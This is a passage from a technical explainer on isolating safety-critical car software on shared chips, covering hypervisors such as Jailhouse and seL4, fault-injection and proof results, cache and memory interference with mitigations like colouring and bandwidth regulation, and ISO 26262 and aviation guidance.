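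Jailhouse needs no device drivers of its own because Linux has already initialised the hardware. Ramsauer and colleagues tried the arrangement on a multicopter with a four-core chip. Flight control ran on two cores and had direct access to the sensor connections, while Linux used the other two for Wi-Fi and camera tracking.

Memory separation relies on **second-stage address translation**. An operating system normally translates the addresses in a program into physical ones, typically in 4-kilobyte pages. Under a hypervisor, the result is an intermediate address, which the processor then translates into a physical one using a table that only the hypervisor can change.

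Suppose the instrument program stores the car's speed in what its operating system treats as page 500. The instrument cell's memory starts at 3,072 MB, which is page 786,432 of the chip's memory, so the second table maps page 500 to page 786,932. If a bug makes Linux in the entertainment cell try to write to page 786,932, the processor finds no entry for that page in that cell's table, blocks the write and hands control to Jailhouse. Jailhouse then stops the entertainment cell, so its screen freezes while the instruments keep working.

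On the AUTOSAR steering controller, one operating system ran all the partitions, so it had to meet ASIL D. Here, even the Linux kernel can fail without overwriting the speed, because the hypervisor runs at a higher privilege level than either operating system.

### Devices and interrupts

The second table applies only to the cores. Without further protection, Linux could make the network controller write incoming data to page 786,932 by DMA. An **input/output memory management unit**, which Arm calls an SMMU, prevents this by translating and checking the addresses that devices use. The hypervisor gives the network controller the same memory limits as the cell that owns it, so the transfer fails.

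Interrupts need similar treatment because a shared interrupt controller routes each device's signal to a core. If Linux could change all the shared settings, it might switch off the CAN controller's interrupt or send every Bluetooth interrupt to core 3. Jailhouse therefore intercepts changes to these settings and lets each cell change only its own interrupts.

On many Arm chips, device interrupts also go to the hypervisor first, and it has to pass them on. Ramsauer and colleagues measured the resulting delay on an Nvidia board. The average response time rose from 0.45 microseconds without Jailhouse to about 1.26 with it. When they put the other guests under heavy load, the longest response time was 5.56 microseconds. Such delays hardly matter for an instrument display that redraws 60 times a second, or about once every 16,700 microseconds.

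Some hardware is difficult to divide between cells. Martins and Pinto point out that the clock, power and reset controls for several devices may share a memory page. Giving Linux that page so that it can switch off Bluetooth might also let it switch off the instrument display. The hypervisor then has to check each request itself, which requires more code. A single graphics processor poses a related problem, because Jailhouse is designed for cells that do not need to share devices. If the entertainment cell owns the graphics processor, the instruments need a simpler way to draw.

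Start-up is another weak point. Martins and Pinto timed how long a small real-time system took to boot on a four-core test board. It took 1.7 seconds without a hypervisor and 6.2 seconds under Jailhouse, which has to wait for Linux to start. Under Bao, a hypervisor that does not depend on Linux, it took 1.7 seconds when started alone but 5.7 seconds when Bao also started a Linux virtual machine. Loading the large Linux image into memory took most of that time. With such a delay, a driver could be on the road before the warning lights worked, even though both virtual machines were running correctly and neither had accessed the other's memory.

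### Flipping bits inside the hypervisor

Cinque and colleagues examined whether a carmaker could use Jailhouse as a "safety element out of context", ISO 26262's term for a component that developers build to meet assumed requirements. The integrator later checks those requirements against the real vehicle. The researchers tested how well Jailhouse isolated its cells by injecting faults, as testers had done with the Camry's tasks.

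Their board had two cores. Linux ran on core 0, and the real-time system FreeRTOS ran on core 1 with about 20 small tasks, one of which blinked a light. The researchers flipped random bits in processor registers, which hold the values a core is working on, while the core was executing one of two hypervisor functions. One function handles blocked or intercepted operations, and the other handles requests from guests. They left out the interrupt handler because a wrong interrupt number leads to a predictable error.

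Each test lasted a minute. At medium intensity, the researchers changed one register in every hundredth call to the function. At high intensity, they changed several registers in every fiftieth call. The paper's text does not give the total number of runs.

| Faults | Outcome | Was the fault contained? |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, FreeRTOS core | In most tests, the cell kept working | Yes |
| Medium, FreeRTOS core | In 30% of tests, the whole system stopped | No |
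| Medium, FreeRTOS core | In a few tests, only the FreeRTOS core stopped, and Linux could reclaim it | Yes |
| High, Linux core | Jailhouse rejected the request to create the FreeRTOS cell | Yes |
| High, FreeRTOS core | The cell did nothing, but Jailhouse listed it as running | Linux survived, but the status was wrong |

The false status is dangerous because a supervising program that relied on it would not restart the instruments. An alive check like the one in AUTOSAR's Watchdog Manager would catch the failure, since the dead cell would stop reporting.

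The 30% is not the chance that one flipped bit stops the system, because a one-minute test could include many flips. Natural bit flips are also far rarer than those in the test. The researchers put the faults into the hypervisor rather than into Linux, so the result shows that a fault in the shared hypervisor can stop both cells, but not that a faulty entertainment program can break out of its own cell.

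Testing for a breakout requires a different set-up, which Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone proposed in *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (2022). Test partitions send the hypervisor random, malformed or hostile requests while regular partitions do representative work, and a monitor checks whether the regular partitions' data or behaviour changes. The paper also describes how to relate the tests to safety and security standards, but it reports no test runs.

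Both papers date from 2022, and Cinque and colleagues tested a version of Jailhouse from February 2020. Later experiments have mainly measured timing. Martins and Pinto compared Jailhouse with three other hypervisors and found that it slowed a Linux guest by less than 1% when nothing else was running. They also found that Jailhouse delivers waiting interrupts in order of arrival rather than priority, so an urgent interrupt may have to wait behind a less urgent one for the same cell.

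### A robot arm with and without partitions

In 2026, Yen, Huang and colleagues published *Jiao*, a design for industrial robots that uses Jailhouse. A robot arm poses much the same problem as a car, because motor control has to run on time while camera software and user programs compete for the same chip. The researchers used a D9340 chip with four Arm Cortex-A55 cores and a separate real-time core. The control program exchanged data with the arm's motors 1,000 times a second over EtherCAT, an industrial form of Ethernet.

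They recorded network traffic for ten minutes with all the software sharing one system, and for another ten with the control program in its own partition and the same workload replayed. They then calculated each cycle's jitter, the difference between its length and the typical length of about 1,000 microseconds.

| Jitter | Shared system | Separate partition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
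| 99% of cycles stayed within | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Largest value | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles off by more than 50 µs | 2.04% | None |

The rare, large delays matter most for safety, and the largest fell by a factor of almost ten. But the control program did not miss a cycle even on the shared system, so the experiment shows better timing rather than a prevented failure. It also covers only one kind of workload, and Yen and colleagues left fault injection for future work.

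Some jitter remains partly because cells with separate cores still share caches and the connection to main memory. *Virtualizing Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2021) describes earlier tests in which Jailhouse kept programs on different cores apart much better than Linux did, but had no means of isolating their memory traffic.

Jailhouse controls who may write to a shared buffer but does not check what they write. In Jiao, Yen and colleagues therefore add a checksum, a sequence number and a time stamp to each message. These resemble AUTOSAR's E2E protection, except that the time stamp can also reveal a delay that builds up slowly.

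A third cell monitors the control program and can cut the motors' power or apply the brakes. This works if the control program hangs, but if the hypervisor itself fails, as it did in 30% of the medium-intensity tests by Cinque and colleagues, the third cell may stop too. The motor circuit should therefore switch itself off if that cell's regular signal stops.

### What a proof covers

Tests can only sample what a hypervisor might have to handle. A single request with two 32-bit values has about 18 billion billion possible combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years, but a mathematical proof can cover every combination.

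The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel that can also serve as a hypervisor. A microkernel handles only tasks that need the highest privilege, such as dividing memory and passing messages, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. On seL4, a program can use memory or contact another program only if it holds a "capability", a permission that the kernel manages.

Researchers wrote a precise specification of the kernel and proved several statements about it, using software that checks every step of the argument:

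- **Functional correctness** means that the kernel's C code always behaves as the specification requires. This also rules out whole classes of bugs, such as buffer overflows, according to seL4.
- **Binary correctness** means that the compiled program does what the C code says, so a compiler error cannot undermine the result. This proof exists only for some processor types.
- **Integrity** means that a program cannot change data without permission.
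- **Confidentiality** means that a program cannot learn information without permission.

Integrity is the most relevant property for freedom from interference. If the entertainment system holds no capability for the instruments' memory, it cannot change the stored speed through any sequence of requests to the kernel.

The conclusion holds only under certain assumptions, which the project lists in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones for a car are:

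- The hardware works as its documentation says. The proof does not apply if a stray particle changes the memory.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (for Arm) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, as is the handling of caches.
- Devices that use DMA are either absent or do not misbehave. Otherwise, someone has to verify their drivers too.

The first assumption excludes the faults that Cinque and colleagues injected, so a proved kernel could also stop if a bit flipped in one of its registers. Tests that flip bits will rarely uncover a programming mistake that needs an unusual sequence of requests, so a carmaker needs evidence about both kinds of fault. Error-correcting memory and lockstep cores can make the hardware assumption more realistic, and an input/output memory unit can confine devices if the software sets it up correctly.

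The proofs also apply only to particular versions of the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains them, gives the following status:

| Configuration | Status |
|---|---|
| Standard, 64-bit Arm | Correctness, integrity and confidentiality proved; the last in August 2026 |
| Mixed-criticality, RISC-V | Functional correctness proved in June 2026 |
| Mixed-criticality, 64-bit Arm | Proof to be adapted from RISC-V |
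| Several cores, each with its own copy of the kernel | Proof in progress in April 2026 |

The mixed-criticality configuration matters for cars because it lets developers control how much processor time each program gets. Its correctness proof shows that the kernel follows its specification, but not that a particular program will meet its deadline. The proofs were still incomplete in the summer of 2026 for a central computer with several 64-bit Arm cores.

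June Andronick, Proofcraft's chief executive, warns that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified system. In Andronick's talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, the exceptions include unverified configurations and mistakes in how a developer designs or initialises the system. If the start-up code gives the entertainment system a capability to write to the instruments' memory, the kernel will correctly allow the write. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a system that runs on seL4, but not in the fully verified configuration, and that relies on unverified drivers and start-up code.

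### seL4 in NIO's cars

In *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (2024), Ning Qu, who leads the platform software team at the Chinese electric-car maker NIO, reports that NIO's ONVO L60 went into mass production in September 2024 with SkyOS-M, an operating system based on seL4. NIO uses it for body control, which typically includes lights, locks and windows. The team grew from two or three people to about 40.

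SkyOS-M is one of a family of operating systems. Qu's figure of more than 600,000 cars refers to the whole family, so it is not a count of cars with seL4. ChinaEVHome's *NIO’s SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025) reports that SkyOS runs in all three of NIO's brands, but this also refers to the whole family. An earlier NIO presentation on the seL4 website also labelled the company's hypervisor, SkyOS-H, as based on seL4, but Qu's slides no longer do. NIO's documented use of seL4 is therefore as an operating system for body control, not as a hypervisor that separates instruments from entertainment.

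The proofs don't cover most of what NIO built. *Bridging Academia and Industry* (Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy, 2024) lists system services, a driver framework and a layer that lets ordinary programs run on the kernel. Qu described safety certification of the core services as future work. If the L60 uses 64-bit Arm chips, it also went on sale before Proofcraft completed the integrity proof for those chips in 2025.

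### A small single point of failure

A bug in the hypervisor could disable every cell, so the hypervisor, like any partitioning software, must meet the highest ASIL of any function on the chip. That is ASIL B in the instrument example, and it would rise to ASIL D if the carmaker later added an ASIL D function.

Advocates of static partitioning reply that a small hypervisor is much easier to assess than a large operating system. Martins and Pinto counted the lines of code in four of them:

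| Hypervisor | Lines of code | Other software the critical virtual machine relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Bao | 8,423 | Firmware |
| Jailhouse, with its Linux module | 12,109 | Firmware and, arguably, all of Linux in the root cell |
| seL4 | 14,758 | Firmware and a virtual machine manager of 40,223 lines |
| Xen, reduced version | 67,342 | Firmware and, for some features, a privileged virtual machine |

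Cesarano and colleagues put the practical limit for formal proof at roughly 10,000 to 15,000 lines of code, which favours the smaller designs. But the argument for Jailhouse is weakened by its reliance on Linux to load the instrument software and start the cell (last column). A Linux bug could start the cell with damaged code or prevent it from starting. The carmaker would have to either include Linux in the safety case or have the instrument cell check its own software before using it. Bao avoids this problem by starting its guests itself.

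Other designs divide the hypervisor as well. On seL4, each virtual machine has its own manager outside the kernel, so a bug in the entertainment system's manager does not affect the instruments. The instruments' own manager must still meet the same ASIL as the instruments. In *The Quest-V Separation Kernel for Mixed Criticality Systems* (2013), Li, West and Missimer give each virtual machine a separate monitor with at most 4 kilobytes of code. They acknowledge that corruption of these monitors could still compromise the system.

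Even a small hypervisor needs development documents for certification. Cinque and colleagues found no public documents on how Jailhouse's developers had planned and designed it, so a carmaker would have to write them afterwards. Among commercial products, the same paper lists PikeOS, whose supplier follows ISO 26262, and VOSYSmonitor, which complies with the standard at ASIL C. Formal verification does not remove the need for this work. According to the seL4 summit programme (2026), the people who run certification schemes are still reluctant to require formal verification, and Kry10, a company that builds on seL4, has written a safety manual to help customers prepare systems for certification.

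A small hypervisor reduces the risk of programming mistakes because there is less code in which to make them. Its size helps much less against hardware faults. Less code may give a stray particle fewer chances to do harm, but all the cells still share one power supply and one clock. An external watchdog can restart the chip, which may be acceptable for instruments if the screen returns within seconds. A function that must keep working during the restart, such as steering by wire, needs a second computer.

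## Multicore chips: delays through shared caches and memory

Even when a hypervisor gives the instruments their own core, memory region and devices, the entertainment system may still slow them down. Both systems fetch data through the same cache and from the same memory chips, so a fetch by one may have to wait for a fetch by the other. The data arrive unchanged, and no protection unit reports an error.

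Such delays undermine the response-time calculation for the AUTOSAR steering controller, because they lengthen every running time in it. Suppose its three tasks move to one core of a central computer, and traffic from other cores makes them all take 2.05 times as long, about the largest slowdown Martins and Pinto measured under Jailhouse. The steering assistance then needs up to 9.2 ms instead of 3.5 ms, just within its 10 ms deadline. At 2.25 times, their worst result for seL4, it needs up to 12.4 ms, which exceeds the deadline. Execution budgets make the diagnosis harder. A healthy vibration log now takes more than 2 ms, so the operating system terminates it for exceeding its 1.5 ms budget, even though a program on another core caused the delay.

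### Where a request can wait

Cores fetch memory in lines, usually of 64 bytes. The shared cache can keep a given line only in one small group of places, called a set, which typically has 16 places, or ways. If the entertainment system fills all 16 with its own lines, it **evicts** (removes) the instruments' line. If reading a line takes 10 nanoseconds (ns) from the cache and 100 ns from main memory, a program that reads 10,000 evicted lines one after another takes 1 ms instead of 0.1 ms.

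A program can also be delayed when its data are still in the cache. Modern caches continue to serve requests while they fetch missing lines. They record each outstanding miss in a small table and keep evicted modified lines in a **writeback buffer** until the memory can take them. If either fills up, the cache accepts no requests from any core until there is space, which can take hundreds of clock cycles.

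Main memory, or DRAM, consists of banks, each a grid of rows. To read a value, the memory first copies the whole row into the bank's row buffer. Further reads from that row are quick. A request for another row in the same bank causes a row conflict. The bank has to close the first row before opening the second, which takes about 60 ns. Different banks can work in parallel. The memory controller may also reorder requests to make better use of open rows, and it writes data in large batches, during which reads have to wait.

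The **interconnect** lies between the caches and the memory controller, and also carries traffic from the graphics processor and other devices. When several requests arrive at once, an arbiter sets their order. Chip designers usually tune the arbiter's rules for high average speed, so a low-priority request may wait a long time.

### Slowdowns on small Arm chips

In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) measured how much this blocking can slow a program on a Raspberry Pi 3, which has four Arm Cortex-A53 cores. One core repeatedly read an array that fitted in the shared cache, while the other three ran a short loop that wrote to every cache line of a much larger array. The reading program took up to 346 times as long as it did alone. The loop needs no special privileges, so a QM program that keeps clearing a large buffer could do something similar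 by accident.

The researchers then divided the cache equally among the cores. The reading program's miss rate fell from 20.25% to 0.32%, but the program ran about as slowly as before, so evictions were not the main cause. In simulations, the likely cause was the writeback buffer. When a write misses the cache, the cache must fetch one line and usually write another back. The slowdown shrank when the researchers simulated a larger buffer and grew when they enabled prefetchers, circuits that fetch data before a program requests it.

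Realistic programs slowed down less. On the same board, image-processing programs took up to 81 times as long. Small embedded programs were less affected, taking up to 5.4 times as long, because most of their data fitted in the core's private cache. A follow-up paper, *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (Bechtel and Yun, 2020), made the attack stronger by also exploiting how addresses map to the memory chips.

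Martins and Pinto tested the same type of core under four hypervisors. One virtual machine ran benchmarks modelled on automotive and industrial programs, while another used two cores to write continuously to a buffer as large as the 1 MiB shared cache. The benchmarks took up to about 105% longer under Jailhouse, Xen and Bao, and up to 125% longer under seL4. Interrupts also arrived much later:

| Hypervisor | Average interrupt delay | With the interfering virtual machine |
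|---|---|---|
| Bao | 0.84 µs | 7.26 µs |
| Jailhouse | 1.09 µs | 7.73 µs |
| Xen | 2.80 µs | 23.00 µs |
| seL4 | 9.40 µs | 85.94 µs |

Without a hypervisor, the delay was about 0.2 µs. The interfering writes had evicted the hypervisors' code and data from the cache, so the hypervisors had to fetch them from memory before passing on an interrupt. Even an 86 µs delay is small compared with a 10 ms control cycle, but it would use up most of a 100 µs cycle.

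### Newer chips

Most of the latest measurements also come from development boards. The tested hardware closest to that in a car is Nvidia's Orin, a chip family that carmakers use for driver assistance. Researchers usually test it on the Jetson AGX Orin board, whose chip has 12 cores in three clusters of four. Each cluster has a 2 MB L3 cache, and all three share a 4 MB L4 cache.

Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) ran a vision program on one Orin core and an interfering program on another (*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*). The vision program slowed minimally when the two cores were in different clusters and much more when they shared one. A carmaker can therefore protect a critical program by giving it its own cluster, but if the program needs only one core, the other three cannot be used for non-critical work.

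All the clusters still share main memory. If every request needs a different row in the same bank, the bank can deliver one 64-byte line every 60 ns, or about 1,067 MB/s. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, measured 1,042 MB/s on the Orin board in this case. The board's peak rate is 204,800 MB/s, nearly 200 times as much. Newer memory reaches higher peaks mainly by adding banks, and the speed of a single bank has hardly changed.

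A program can exploit this with very little traffic. Suppose the instruments request eight lines from eight banks, which takes 60 ns if the banks work in parallel. Eight interfering requests spread over the same banks add at most 60 ns. If all eight go to one bank, they can delay the line from that bank by 480 ns, and the instruments have to wait for it. On a Raspberry Pi 5, three cores that wrote to one bank made a program on the fourth core take 88 times as long, although together they wrote less than 440 MB/s. Interfering programs that read from all the banks generated the most traffic and caused the smallest slowdown.

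Driver-assistance programs often use a graphics processor (GPU) that shares main memory with the CPU cores. *Ripple* (2026) reports tests on Nvidia's GB10, which shares memory this way but is not a car chip. A stream of GPU requests raised a CPU core's average memory read time from 126.1 to 283.7 ns. In another test, a program on the CPU cores could read about 150 GB/s when the GPU's data fitted in the GPU's own cache, but only about 85 GB/s when it did not. A neural network on the GPU could therefore delay a control program even if that program has all the CPU cores to itself.

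### Dividing the cache

**Cache colouring** is a software method that keeps programs in different sets of a shared cache. In a 2 MiB cache with 16 ways, each way holds 2 MiB / 16 = 128 KiB. An operating system typically assigns memory in pages of 4 KiB, so 128 / 4 = 32 consecutive pages fall into different sets, and the 33rd maps to the same sets as the first. Pages that map to the same sets have the same colour, so this cache has 32 colours. If the hypervisor gives the instruments only pages of colours 0 and 1 and the entertainment system only pages of the other 30, neither can evict the other's cache lines.

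Each colour covers 64 KiB of the cache but also 1/32 of main memory. The chip in the Jailhouse example has 4,096 MB of main memory, so two colours give the instruments the 256 MB they need but only 128 KiB of cache. To get 512 KiB of cache, they would need eight colours, which would reserve 1,024 MB of memory and leave three quarters of it unused.

Colouring also rules out large pages. A 2 MiB page contains all 32 colours, so the hypervisor must use 4 KiB pages, and the processor needs more address translations to cover the same data. In Martins and Pinto's tests, colouring alone slowed the benchmarks by up to about 20%, because of the smaller pages and the smaller share of the cache. With the interfering virtual machine running, the total slowdown still reached about 58%. Colouring had removed almost all the extra cache misses, so the remaining delay came from elsewhere, such as the bus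 or the memory controller. Colouring worked better for interrupts. Reserving a colour for the hypervisor as well brought Bao's interrupt delay almost back to its level without interference.

Many recent Arm chips can divide the ways of a cache in hardware instead. The DynamIQ Shared Unit, which contains the L3 cache, lets software assign groups of four ways to particular cores. This avoids the restrictions on pages, and Pradhan and colleagues found that neither method was consistently better. Both could fail, however:

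- On Orin, the hardware divides the L3 cache but not the L4. When a program that computes depth from stereo images got half of the L3 or less, it slowed down more than with no division at all.
- During long runs of writes, a Cortex-A55 core bypasses the L3 cache and writes straight to memory. On the Rockchip RK3568, such writes made a vision program take 6.2 times as long. Reserving three quarters of the cache for it reduced this only to 6.1.

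Turning off the bypass on the RK3568 lowered the two figures to 2.2 and 1.72, but long runs of writes then fill the cache with data that the program may not need again soon. Developers can also make the critical program small enough to fit in its core's private caches. On another Rockchip chip, the programs that rarely used the shared cache barely slowed down.

### Limiting memory traffic

Dividing the cache does not limit how much traffic reaches main memory. Bandwidth regulation does this by giving each core a budget, much as an execution budget limits a task's time on the core. A limit of 1,000 MB/s, enforced every millisecond, allows 1,000,000 bytes per millisecond, or 1,000,000 / 64 = 15,625 line fetches. MemGuard, a regulator for Linux that Yun helped to develop, enforces such a budget as follows:

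1. A hardware counter in the core counts the lines that it fetches from main memory.
2. When the count reaches 15,625, the counter triggers an interrupt, and the interrupt routine stalls the core.
3. At the end of the millisecond, a timer resets the counter and the core continues.

A core that can fetch 10,000 MB/s uses up this budget in 0.1 ms and then sits idle for 0.9 ms. During the burst, it interferes as much as an unregulated core. As with AUTOSAR's refillable time budgets, the core could also use up one budget just before a reset and the next just after it, making 31,250 fetches in 0.2 ms.

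Bechtel and Yun gave MemGuard a separate budget for writes. A write limit of 100 MB/s reduced the worst slowdown on the Raspberry Pi 3 from 345 times to 1.34 times, and a limit of 50 MB/s reduced it to 1.2 times. The limits slow programs that write heavily to main memory the most. Most of the realistic programs they tested ran almost as fast as without the limits, because those programs write little to main memory.

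Shorter periods make the bursts shorter. With a period of 32 µs, the 1,000 MB/s limit allows 500 fetches, which take 3.2 µs. But MemGuard's timer would then interrupt the core 31,250 times a second, and a program that occasionally copies a large block of data would stall even if its average traffic was low. Zuepke, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *ETM2*, describe two ways to avoid most of the interrupts:

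- **MemPol**, an earlier regulator, uses a separate core to read the counters every few microseconds and halt any core that has exceeded its budget. A core can overshoot its budget between two readings.
- **ETM²** uses Arm's built-in tracing hardware to count fetches and measure the period. It interrupts the core only when the budget runs out.

The required interrupt is not available on Orin, and on NXP's i.MX8 and i.MX93 chips the cores share it. Manufacturers also normally disable access to the debugging and tracing hardware in finished products, because an attacker could use it to get around the kernel's or hypervisor's protection. A carmaker would have to weigh that risk against the better timing.

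The attack on a single memory bank poses a more basic problem, because a budget of 1,000 MB/s hardly restrains it when one bank cannot deliver much more than that. In a simulated four-core chip, Sullivan and colleagues had to limit three cores to a combined 53 MB/s, or about 828 fetches per millisecond, to keep the fourth from slowing by more than about 10%. Without a limit, the same three cores could use more than 5,000 MB/s.

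A proposed regulator counts the fetches from each memory bank separately. With eight banks limited to 53 MB/s each, a program that spreads its accesses evenly can use 424 MB/s. Non-critical programs ran 5.74 times as fast on average as they did under a single limit for the whole memory. The critical program took at most 13% longer than when it ran alone. The circuit adds less than 0.5% to the chip's area and lowers its maximum clock speed by 3%. So far it exists only in simulation, and a carmaker cannot add it to a finished chip.

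Software can also reserve whole banks for particular programs, much as colouring reserves sets. This requires knowing which addresses belong to which bank. On Orin, eight formulas determine the bank, each combining seven to nine bits of the address. Sullivan and colleagues had to work out these formulas by timing pairs of memory accesses.

### Hardware support: MPAM

Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM) is an optional extension of Arm's processor architecture. Each memory request carries the number of the partition that sent it. Caches and memory controllers that support MPAM can use this number to reserve cache space for a partition, set its minimum or maximum bandwidth, or give it priority over others. Because the number travels with the request, these controls could also work outside the core's own cluster, such as in a shared L4 cache.

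Chip makers decide which of these controls to build, and Arm leaves many details of their behaviour unspecified. Zuepke and colleagues point out that results from one chip therefore do not transfer easily to another, and that Arm did not design MPAM primarily for real-time work. For example, a guaranteed share of bandwidth does not by itself limit how long a single request can wait in a queue.

Suitable chips were scarce until recently. In November 2025, a developer asked in the mailing-list thread *Add basic mpam driver* where to rent Arm machines with MPAM. Ben Horgan (2025) knew of none and suggested a Radxa Orion board, whose firmware lacked a table that the driver needs. Linux gained the driver on 3 December, according to the *History log of /linux/drivers/resctrl/mpam_devices.c*. In the same month, *A First Practical Look at Arm's MPAM for Real-Time Systems* (Pradhan, Ottaviano and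 colleagues, 2025) presented the first practical evaluation on a commercially available board, the same Radxa model. It tested the division of the cache and a control that shares out bandwidth in set proportions. A carmaker that wants to rely on MPAM would have to repeat such tests on its own chip.

### A measured maximum is not a bound

To choose budgets and check deadlines, engineers need a program's **worst-case execution time**, the longest it can take on its core under any permitted activity elsewhere on the chip. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* notes that the scheduler does not control how other cores affect this time. A common way to measure their effect is to run the program alone, run it again beside programs that stress the cache and memory, and divide the second time by the first. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for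 high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) computes this ratio for individual regions of code to find those that slow down most.

The measured slowdown depends on the stress program. With programs that read from memory, Bechtel and Yun never slowed the image-processing benchmarks by more than 2.3 times. Replacing the reads with writes produced the 81-fold slowdown. An engineer who had tested only reads and added a 50% margin would have planned for a slowdown of 3.45 times, and the slowdown measured with writes was more than 20 times that.

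Testing at maximum load can miss the worst slowdown. Pradhan and colleagues found that, without partitioning, the slowdown often peaked when the interfering program's data were about as large as the shared cache. It fell with more data because the interfering program itself had to wait for main memory and so evicted cache lines less often. The single-bank attack also did more harm with less traffic. Martins and Pinto warn that their interfering program may not represent the worst case.

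A mathematical analysis could provide a true bound on the delay. *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026) derives one and constructs a workload that reaches it. The proof covers only a restricted class of designs with known arbitration rules, and someone has to show separately that the real chip satisfies the proof's assumptions.

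That is difficult because manufacturers do not publish everything that matters. Sullivan and colleagues had to estimate the row timing of Orin's memory because they found no public figures. Pradhan and colleagues had to test whether the L3 caches on two Rockchip chips scramble the addresses, which would have defeated colouring. Engineers may also overlook a shared resource. According to *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025), most research has dealt with the cache, the bus and main memory, and little with other shared parts. The paper examines contention in the input/output memory management unit, which also stops devices from writing into another virtual machine's memory.

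### How aviation deals with the problem

Aircraft manufacturers face the same delays, and their regulators have written guidance for multicore chips. The current US document, the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *AC 20-193* (2024), warns that interference could leave safety-critical software without enough time to finish its work. The European regulator has a matching document, and both succeed the position paper CAST-32A. Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, quotes that paper's definition of "robust time partitioning", under which no partition uses more than its allotted time on its own core, whatever the partitions on the other cores are doing.

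Jean, Mutuel and Soulat (2020), in *Assurance of Multicore Processors*, a research report for the FAA that does not represent its policy, explain how a manufacturer could build the evidence. In their usage, interference means any change in the processor's behaviour that software on one core experiences because of activity on another. ISO 26262 uses the word more narrowly, for failures that spread. Their analysis has roughly these steps:

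1. Engineers list the interference paths, meaning combinations of cores or devices that may use the same part of the chip at the same time. One path might be core 0 and a network controller, both using main memory.
2. They test the paths. If interference occurs on a path and the system cannot tolerate it, the path counts as an interference channel, and they have to deal with it, for instance by changing the chip's configuration.
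3. For the interference that remains, they add a penalty to the execution time measured on one core alone. With a 30% penalty, a 2 ms program counts as 2.6 ms.
4. They justify to the regulator why it should trust the penalty.

The last step is the hardest. Jean and colleagues state that nobody, not even the chip's manufacturer, can test every combination, so the applicant should agree early with the regulator on how to select the tests and when to stop. They also advise considering interference when choosing the chip, because some chips lack the counters needed to observe it.

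Engineers can set the penalty by stressing every path as hard as possible. This penalty does not depend on what the other programs do, but it may be too large to be useful. If four programs on four cores each take four times as long, a single core could run them one after another in the same time.

Jean and colleagues describe a less pessimistic method, which uses test programs that access memory in much the same way as the real software. The smaller penalty is valid only while the real software accesses memory in that pattern. This is a serious restriction in a car, where the entertainment system may receive new apps every month. The carmaker would have to repeat the analysis after such updates or enforce the pattern with a bandwidth limit.

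### What ISO 26262 requires

ISO 26262 has no procedure as specific as the one in the aviation guidance, but its general rule that partitions must share resources without interference still applies. Developers must also make an upper estimate of the software's execution time. If cache or memory traffic from a QM program can make an ASIL B instrument program miss a deadline set by a safety requirement, the two programs lack freedom from interference, even if they run in separate virtual machines.

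The standard does not require developers to list every interference path on the chip, use particular stress programs or stay below a particular slowdown, and its guidance on multicore chips is informative (non-binding). One carmaker may therefore rely on a few measurements and a generous margin, while another regulates all memory traffic, and the assessor has to judge whether each argument is good enough.

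A watchdog with a suitable time window can cover some of the remaining uncertainty, because it can detect at run time that the instruments are late, whichever shared resource caused the delay. Steering cannot wait for a restart, so a carmaker can run it on a microcontroller with its own memory, either a separate chip or an independent part of the same one. The steering program then does not compete for the large cache and main memory, but it also cannot use the faster cores.

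## Linux in the car: certify the kernel or check it from outside

A steering program fits on its own microcontroller, but a rear-view camera or blind-spot monitor often needs the large processors of a central computer. Carmakers increasingly want to run such functions on Linux. *Enhancing automotive HPC safety with Linux*, a technical paper by Schlosser from Elektrobit, gives several reasons: many developers already know its programming interfaces, it supports many kinds of hardware, and a carmaker can change suppliers.

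The Linux kernel, the privileged core of the system, is hard to certify. It has tens of millions of lines of code, compared with about 12,000 for the Jailhouse hypervisor, although a car uses only a fraction of them. Its developers never followed ISO 26262, and they release a new version every two to three months.

### How Linux separates programs

A **process** is a running program with its own address space, which the kernel protects using the processor's memory management unit. If a media player tries to write outside its address space, the kernel normally terminates the player.

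**Control groups** limit how much of a shared resource a set of processes may use. If a carmaker allows the entertainment programs 200 ms of processor time in every 100 ms on a four-core chip, they can use at most two cores on average. A carmaker can also limit memory. A media player that starts at 500 MB and leaks 10 MB a minute reaches a 2,000 MB limit after 150 minutes. The kernel then ends the player, and the camera program keeps its memory.

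**Namespaces** determine which files, devices and network connections a process can see. A **container** is a group of processes restricted in this way. Unlike a virtual machine, it has no operating system of its own, so it starts faster and needs less memory.

The Linux company Red Hat combines these methods in a "QM partition", described in *Mixed criticality concepts and design* from CentOS, the community project that develops the public version of the software. All the QM programs run inside one container with its own tools for starting and stopping programs. Critical programs outside can monitor and stop the QM programs, which cannot see anything outside their partition. If memory runs short, the kernel can end individual QM programs or, as a last resort, the whole partition.

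### The kernel as a route for failures

The kernel enforces all these limits, but nothing in ordinary Linux enforces limits on the kernel. A failure could spread as follows:

1. Someone plugs in a USB stick with a damaged file system, and the media player asks the kernel to read a song from it.
2. A bug in the kernel's file-system code makes it write past the end of a buffer.
3. The processor allows the write because the kernel runs in privileged mode. The write lands in the camera program's data.
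4. The driver sees a wrong or frozen image while reversing.

The media player stayed within its limits throughout. It could also delay the camera program without a stray memory write, if its request made the kernel hold a lock that the camera program needed. A kernel crash would stop both programs. AUTOSAR warns that an operating system and drivers running in privileged mode can become a common cause of failure.

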